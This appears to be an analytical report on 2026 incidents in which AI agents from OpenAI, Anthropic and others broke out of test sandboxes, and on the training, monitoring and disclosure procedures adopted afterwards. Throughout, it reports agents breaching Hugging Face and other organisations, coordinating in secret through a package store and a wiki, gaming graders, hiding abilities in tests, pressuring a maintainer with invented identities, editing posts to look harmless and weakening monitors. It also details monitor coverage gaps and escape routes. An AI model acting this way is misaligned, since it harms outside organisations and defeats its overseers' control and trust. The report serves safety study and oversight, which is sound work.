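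The standard for safeguards has a similar gap. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened its requirements for sufficiently minimising a risk. The AI Lab Watch blog, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version clearly better than the first but complained that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that a safeguard worked. Civil aviation regulators use numerical limits on risk, but OpenAI's advisers have no such limit to compare with the remaining risk of a cyberattack.

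The companies can reply that they do not treat a threshold as a sharp line between safe and dangerous. OpenAI treats its test results as lower bounds, and it began strengthening its controls on Astra while still unsure about the classification. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose. An uncertain threshold may also be better than none. Before OpenAI had one, its staff could watch internet forums for misuse of GPT-2, but they had not agreed on a level of ability at which they would change how they trained the next model.

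That reply is reasonable as long as the company becomes more careful when its measurements get worse. OpenAI did so in August, when it paused some of its work. Its decision to release Astra in September is harder to assess, because it also reported that the model could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI relied on other evidence that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break the rules, but much of that evidence came from tests, and Astra had been able to hide its abilities in tests when told to.

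MIRI's criticism is also difficult to answer without making the policies less binding. In 2024 Anthropic responded to the weakness of its tests by replacing some specific rules with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. In 2026 it replaced its lists of future controls with recommendations for strong arguments. These changes better reflect what the company knows. But an auditor can check whether a listed control is in place, whereas someone has to judge whether an argument is strong. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer on his staff usually make that judgement.

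## AI agents that acted outside their test environments in 2026

Between April and September 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered the systems of several outside organisations without permission. Most of these incidents happened while people were training or testing the agents, often with safeguards switched off, so rules that apply only at release could not have prevented them. The hacking was new, but staff allowed it through mistakes familiar from older industries. They trusted a barrier that nobody had tested, or saw a warning and let the work continue.

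### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software from a shared internal package store.

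The first signs of trouble came two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent in a training run on 12 May that needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet connections.

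On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the store, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store, removed the shared login and told the manufacturer about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood that the agents were working together.

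OpenAI closed the route the agents had used and ran the same kind of test again, but agents reached the internet by another route the next day. Los Alamos had responded similarly to Harry Daghlian's death, when it banned working alone but kept assembling plutonium by hand.

On the evening of 8 July an agent started a new message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

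Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been breached. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, concerned about whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which agents were now also attacking. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared findings on 20 July and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

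OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July, but did not stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some could have led to an earlier response. The decision of 27 June seems to have mattered most, since a halt then would have come two weeks before the intrusion. The people on call had to judge for themselves how serious it was that agents were talking to each other. OpenAI had no list of agent behaviours that staff must escalate, and began to draw one up only after the intrusion.

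OpenAI also calculates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, responders did get an alert on 27 June and did not stop the run.

### What OpenAI and METR concluded about the cause

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that it had trained to persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

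Training had made this behaviour more likely. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. When OpenAI reviewed the model's training, it found cases where the model had got an answer by breaking into a part of the system it was not supposed to touch, and had been rewarded for it. Such probing became more common as one training run went on. As with the sign error of 2019, the training rewarded behaviour nobody wanted, and staff found out afterwards.

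METR, working with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. In METR's account, the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of an effort to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get round this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check. OpenAI instead writes that the agents were trying to find the solutions online, and Fortune (2026) likewise reports that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

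METR's explanation fits the order of events better, because agents that already had the flags had little reason to steal them. With 700 agents involved, though, both motives probably played a part. Removing the impossible tasks might have eliminated the motive METR describes, but restricting access to the answers would not have.

METR describes the limits of its investigation at length. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that made frequent mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own conduct, so the account of who saw which alert and what they decided comes only from OpenAI.

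The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of future incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

### Isolation that neither developer nor contractor had checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found that across six of these runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. As Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all six runs involved test environments from a contractor called Irregular. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

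Someone could have discovered this in a minute by trying to open a public web page from one of the machines. The US Navy's submarine rules would have required a signed record of that test before the work began. But each company could easily assume that the other had checked, much as the three organisations responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had relied on one another. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which gives one party a reason to check but doesn't settle who should have checked in April.

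Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models reasonably took the systems they found to be part of the exercise. This explanation fits some of the runs better than others. An internal test model stopped on its own when it worked out that its target was real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, also recognised that it was attacking a real company, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A correct instruction about internet access might have changed what the models did, but a sealed environment would have protected the three organisations whatever the models concluded.

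### Open internet access without live monitoring

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' hacking filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

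A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

These actions began on 25 July. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, so it noticed only on 28 July, when its general security system flagged unusual traffic. Staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The OpenAI staff who responded to an alert on 27 June had also known which test was behind it, but they let the test continue.

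AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It had also not told the agents what they must not do online, according to Out-Law, citing the institute's technical report. OpenAI notes that AISI nonetheless classed GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services that the task did not require.

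In some of AISI's runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. This seems to support OpenAI's explanation of its own incident. But other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so removing impossible tasks would probably reduce this behaviour but not end it.

### A stop mechanism that failed

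OpenAI had much better monitoring by September, but an agent still reached the internet. On 20 September, a research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post without internet access. When its permitted searches failed, it tested the network restrictions, found a gap and contacted another company's chatbot. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the model sent the chatbot at least 20 queries.

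The monitor detected this about 15 minutes after the connection, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. About two and a half hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had written that it expected staff to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

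The agents at Hugging Face had spread from one machine to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so a delay of two and a half hours could matter a great deal with a more harmful agent. Regular drills with a planted violation would probably have exposed the broken switch. They would also have shown whether the person who acknowledges an alert knows that stopping the run is now their job.

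In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI said its safety case for this training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. The second held that day, but a wider search found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way, and the monitor had rated some of those cases as less serious than OpenAI expected. Some reviews had treated an attempt as a failure because the agent did not get the information it requested, even though its request had left the sandbox. A sceptical reader of the safety case could have raised the problem of recognising such escapes beforehand.

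OpenAI paused training that involved tools for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October.

### No rule on whom to tell, or when

On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health scheme, and opened both public and private files. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. In those 30 days, the company published its report on Hugging Face and released Astra.

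In the table, the detection delay runs from the first unauthorised entry or action to the day the developer or tester recognised the incident. The disclosure delay runs from that day to the first public statement, except in the Medicare case, where it ends with the notice to the government. Cyber Daily dates AISI's statement to 4 August.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Detection delay | Disclosure delay | Stated cause |
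|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 54 days | 30 days | An agent searching for spending data went beyond its authority |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 6 days | A misunderstanding with a contractor left internet access open |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 9 days | 1 day | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents |
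| Hacking challenge (AISI) | 25 to 28 July | 3 days | 7 days | Open internet access, hard or faulty tasks, no purpose-built monitoring |
| Training run (OpenAI) | 20 September | About 15 minutes | 5 days | A gap in the network restrictions |

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion within a day, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit. In the Medicare case, nobody outside the company seems to have been asking about it. Anthropic has a better record of disclosing incidents without outside pressure. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing, but it notified them three days after it had identified all the incidents and told the public three days later.

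Even a delay of a few days may have mattered to other testers. Anthropic knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. On 25 July, agents in AISI's tests began taking unsanctioned actions, nearly all of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic lists Irregular and the affected organisations as the parties it notified on 27 July. If a rule had required developers to warn everyone testing the same model within a day, the warning could have reached AISI while its tests were still running.

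The way OpenAI classified incidents also led it not to disclose one of them. In May, its agents had used a German wiki as a message board for getting round restrictions. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers found 15,000 edits by searching the internet, and that OpenAI had known about the incident without disclosing it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports the company's explanation that it treated the Hugging Face incident as a security incident because outsiders suffered a breach, and the wiki as misalignment similar to behaviour it had already described in public. OpenAI also pointed out that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

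The distinction makes sense for deciding whom to compensate, but it works badly as a warning system. In May, the agents on the wiki did much the same thing as the agents at the start of the Hugging Face attack in July. Under its classification, OpenAI was least likely to share near misses outside the company, although nuclear utilities report such events to INPO.

Other disclosures took even longer. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents. According to The Indian Express, one dated from October 2025, and Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. Doan lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies whose models had committed breaches in recent months.

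### Known harm, and why the reports cannot give a rate

The known harm is mostly stolen data and credentials, and the work of cleaning up. The agents took four private code repositories, some private data and many credentials from Hugging Face, and tried but failed to change the company's source code. They also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research network, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

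In Anthropic's most serious case, Claude accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, 15 outside computers ran malicious software that Claude had published, one of which belonged to a security firm whose credentials Claude then used. Australian officials said the agent in the Medicare portal had not seen anyone's personal data. AISI found no real harm from its tests but concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

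It is tempting to add up the incidents and ask how often agents do this. When OpenAI published its six further cases, it warned that they did not show how common misalignment was, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports. The warning is correct, and a simple formula shows why:

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one developer has twenty incidents, detects half of them and publishes all ten that it detects. A second developer has forty, detects a tenth of them and publishes half of those, so it reports only two. The second has had twice as many incidents but looks five times as safe. Regulators or customers who judged companies by these counts would penalise the ones that searched most thoroughly for incidents.

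The share of incidents that companies detect also changes over time. OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about its agents' behaviour by late September and more than 100 by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company was still reviewing old records, so the number could have grown even if there were no new incidents between those dates.

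Calculating a rate also requires the total number of runs, which companies seldom publish. Anthropic and AISI did publish totals, but they counted different things. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, across many kinds of test, and found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI counted any action beyond the scope of one hard challenge with internet access, and found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where agents have more safeguards and usually easier tasks.

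Developers also cannot be sure what share of incidents their own monitors detect. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

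## Training procedures adopted after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in 2026, for two weeks in August and for eleven days in September. It used the pauses to rebuild the systems in which its models train, then set out what staff should have to show before a run goes ahead. In June, on-call staff had decided for themselves whether a hacking test could continue. By November, every OpenAI research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case. Most of the evidence that the new procedures work comes from OpenAI. Two outside researchers found several ways round its monitoring, though they examined the system as it stood in July.

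### The August pause

OpenAI first paused RL training of the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the pause followed the intrusion into Hugging Face and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, until 28 August according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Meanwhile, staff did smaller runs to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards held.

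OpenAI also stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then assessed each kind of work before letting it resume. A pause like this also delays safety researchers, who need to run the same models, so OpenAI gave their work priority when it moved projects into more secure environments.

Monitoring expanded at the same time. Software now checks how a model uses its tools and passes anything worrying to automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of actions for signs of theft, damage or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that the company was committed to higher standards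 even when they slowed its development.

### The September pause and the restart

The August measures did not prevent the escape of 20 September. OpenAI had already cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training and built what it calls an offline world, a saved copy of web pages where models can still learn to search, browse and use applications. A model found a mistake in the network settings and got out. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), OpenAI says the second pause began with that escape and ended on 1 October.

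During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its best hacking agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines (programs that imitate a separate computer), and a way for supposedly isolated agents to communicate through shared hardware. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI fixed flaws in several virtual machines and added checks for agents that try to work together in secret.

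One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that the root cause had been fixed in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but that no new version had been released. A search for publicly known vulnerabilities would have missed it, so OpenAI had good reason to attack its own barriers as well as check them for known flaws.

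OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker than concluding that they had found no route at all, and a heading in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* refers to "novel paths to the internet" that the agents found. OpenAI's confidence in its barriers therefore depends partly on its monitors, and some of those routes may become usable if a model learns to evade the monitors.

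OpenAI plans to keep the live internet out of frontier training until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget notes that OpenAI has not said what those improvements would be. OpenAI also says that training and "most evaluation" can do without the live internet, so some tests may still use it. A similar exception at Chelyabinsk-70 led to the deaths of two experienced men, because one step of a remotely operated experiment still had to be done by hand.

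### What a safety case for training should contain

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in RL training. The company's paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier RL run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

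The table pairs some of the guidelines with failures they might have prevented or limited. The veto comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, and the other guidelines come from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

| Guideline | Earlier failure |
|---|---|
| Check training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and penalise cheating | Training had rewarded a model for breaking into parts of a system |
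| Attack the sandbox, and every service the model can touch, using versions of the model in training | Agents reached the internet through a shared package store |
| Monitor runs live, and pause them automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time | Staff let a test continue after an alert in June |
| Store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them | An agent in a British test edited its own posts to look harmless |
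| Let each of several senior leaders veto a run | On-call staff had to judge the risk alone |

The checks on tasks and graders, the programs or models that score attempts, matter because a model can learn to cheat even if cheating rarely works. Suppose that full marks are 1 and an honest attempt earns h on average. A shortcut earns full marks with probability p, and the grader catches it with probability d and deducts a penalty c. Training then favours the shortcut when

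p − dc > h

Honest attempts at an impossible task never succeed, so without a penalty, a shortcut that works 2 per cent of the time scores better than honest work. If the grader catches half of all shortcut attempts and deducts 0.1 each time, the shortcut scores −0.03 on average and training discourages it. If the grader catches only a tenth, the shortcut averages 0.01 and training still favours it. On a task that honest attempts solve 30 per cent of the time, the same shortcut would score worse than honest work even without a penalty. Removing impossible tasks therefore reduces the need for a perfect grader, though it does not help with solvable tasks on which cheating is easy.

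OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders marked down suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to leave it out and cheat anyway, and the monitors would lose some of their best evidence. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set the rates that would block the run.

According to IT之家, those with a veto would include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This would give the head of safety a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks, since the chief executive can act without the group. It would also bring OpenAI closer to the US Navy's submarine programme, although everyone with a veto would work for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and some ordinary technical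 staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all.

OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but also to describe any that occur as minor. Records that nobody can alter would make incidents harder to understate, if someone outside the team reads them.

Another guideline covers models that help train other models. If staff discover that such a model is misaligned, they should be able to trace where they used it to write training data or score answers. Otherwise they could shut it down and still pass its faults on to a successor.

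### How OpenAI stops a run

In September the monitor noticed the escape, but the run did not stop automatically. On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has its own identity number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job is still allowed to continue. Once a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses further requests, and within 35 seconds the model can produce nothing more for that job.

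The control is built into the software that runs the models because OpenAI's researchers write many different programs and change them often, and a stop command inside each program would be easy to leave out or break. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests until it recovers. The designers of the Pajarito machines relied on gravity for a similar reason.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that refusal on failure already applied to frontier research and would soon cover the rest. OpenAI also searches for models running outside Control Room, because the system could not stop them.

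The 35 seconds start only when a person or a system orders a stop. In September a person acknowledged the alert about 18 minutes after the model reached the internet. If that person had ordered a stop immediately and Control Room had worked, the run would have ended within another minute instead of continuing for hours. But the rules OpenAI announced in August allow up to 30 minutes for an alert, then another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm, so a run could continue for an hour without breaking either rule.

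CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a research program may keep running after Control Room cuts it off from the model. A program that an agent has already started could finish its work. OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs the system has stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether Control Room works as designed, or whether it interrupts work so often that staff might be tempted to make it less sensitive.

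Control Room also helps enforce the safety-case rule by requiring every job that uses a model as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, much as the Navy cannot certify a submarine if a record is missing. However, the software can check only that someone has approved the case, not whether the case is sound. The Ministry of Defence, for example, approved a seriously flawed safety case for the Nimrod.

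### Reviews before staff use and release

The September guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an October disclosure that, in two runs, agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened safety monitoring. The article reports that neither run stopped automatically and that OpenAI said it would require a monitoring safety case for every category of work.

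OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a review that also covers later stages. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet know how far to trust the model. The model needs more access once staff and customers start to use it, so its alignment and the controls around it matter more.

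This fills part of a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards before internal use only for the most dangerous models. It is less clear who decides. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review a decision and that a board committee oversees it. With that wording, OpenAI does not commit to a formal review by the group each time.

OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the clearest sign that testing can change a decision. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the model's problems in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi. She said it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done for users, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

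OpenAI gave up a release because of the model's behaviour in tests, before it could harm a customer, which is how a stop before release should work. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company with no safety programme might have made the same choice about an assistant that misled its customers. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the base model for more RL training, so it probably lost less than it would have by abandoning the model completely.

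### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic also halted external hacking evaluations, paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and reassigned engineers, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Halting the evaluations directly addressed the misunderstanding that had let Claude break into three organisations, but Anthropic temporarily learned less about what its models could do.

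Anthropic later delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that the decision was independent of any security incidents. The delay is still useful evidence about competition, since Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause partly because it feared that rivals would get ahead. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic could respond by holding back its own next large model unless a rival caught up. A pause puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors slow down too, even without a formal agreement.

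Comparable accounts from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are hard to find. All three may have tightened their training procedures privately, but outsiders cannot assess unpublished changes. Google DeepMind and Meta had also reported incidents with their own agents, so OpenAI's unusually detailed posts are weak evidence of which company has the worst problem.

### What OpenAI discloses, and what reviewers found

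On 16 September OpenAI published its framework for disclosing misalignment. According to The Indian Express, researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI intends to tell the public about some incidents before it has finished investigating or fixing them. If the company had followed this practice in May, other developers might have learned about the agents on the German wiki before the attack on Hugging Face.

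Under the framework, senior staff still judge which incidents matter. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. The October report on agents that weakened monitoring suggests the framework has had some effect.

The most useful outside evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, which each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort on company computers that stayed in the building.

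CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that between 75 and 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. No monitor could catch misbehaviour in the rest. A monitor that recognised 90 per cent of the misbehaviour in eligible traffic would catch between 68 and 85 per cent overall, if misbehaviour were equally common in all traffic. The share caught could be lower if agents misbehaved more often in the ineligible traffic.

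Besides the flaw that could have hidden agents' actions, the researchers found settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to use all of their user's permissions. An agent could have exploited these weaknesses, but the findings do not show that any did. The reviewers had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary on 22 October.

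The review tested the system as it existed on or before 21 July, so it gives little evidence about how well the later version works. However, two people with good access found serious problems in three weeks, which is a strong reason to have them test the system again.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not say what it had removed. OpenAI knew the most about the problems and also had to pay to fix them. INPO's evaluations were not public either, but insurers read them and could act on the findings.

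### Embedded evaluators

In September, after Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe the work:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
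|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | One run in the first phase; the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is undecided |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests after training are | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only internally |
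| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment closely matches what a safety case for training must prove. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its controls, that demanding tests do not provoke it to try, that it has not tried during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If Apollo found strong evidence against any of these, OpenAI would have to rely more on the others or on containment.

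Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can study only the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. This improves on the summer review, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

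Access to people is more restricted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR, republished by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's researchers can speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the researchers can establish it independently.

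At Peach Bottom, outside engineers reported what they had seen to the regulator. An OpenAI employee who knows that a safety case leaves out a problem would have to speak to Apollo with the company's knowledge, and that could easily discourage them from speaking. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said that Altman had overpromised and that the company was quietly withdrawing the promise.

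OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Some restrictions are reasonable, since an evaluator might later work for a competitor. But as thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator could confirm that a model behaves well in tests without learning that a manager had ignored a veto. All four projects could produce useful results, but in that respect the first phase gives evaluators much less access than Altman promised.

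### Whether safety cases can bear the weight

OpenAI now uses safety cases to support decisions that researchers did not originally design them for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It counted training as part of development but was mainly concerned with deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also defines a safety case in terms of deployment.

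An RL run is meant to give a model new abilities, and these may include finding a way out of the sandbox. The Nimrod's safety case had to account for an aircraft that had aged over thirty years, whereas a model can change significantly in weeks. A safety case written before the run would therefore need to specify the level of ability up to which it holds. Staff would have to measure the model repeatedly and stop the run if the model passed that level before they had updated the safety case. OpenAI's plan to attack its sandboxes with intermediate versions of the model is a sensible step in this direction.

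Such attacks provide limited evidence. If OpenAI runs 1,000 independent escape attempts and all of them fail, it can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of escape is below about 3 in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, 100,000 similar attempts could still produce 300 escapes. To be equally confident that 100,000 attempts would produce fewer than one escape on average, OpenAI would need about 300,000 failures in a row. The real risk is lower because agents in ordinary training try to escape much less often than agents told to do so. But the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face learned from one another.

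Running many tests cannot make up for leaving a hazard out of them. thezvi worries that the guidelines encourage developers to list known risks and treat the list as complete. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a barrier stops it or the model gives up. That seems right, because repeated attempts are evidence against the claim that the model is aligned, and a near miss lets developers find this out before harm is done.

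People also disagree about what a safety case for training should prove. OpenAI argues that the risk remaining after several layers of protection is acceptable. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that the company assumes RL must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a developer should be allowed to train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that working out how is the developer's problem.

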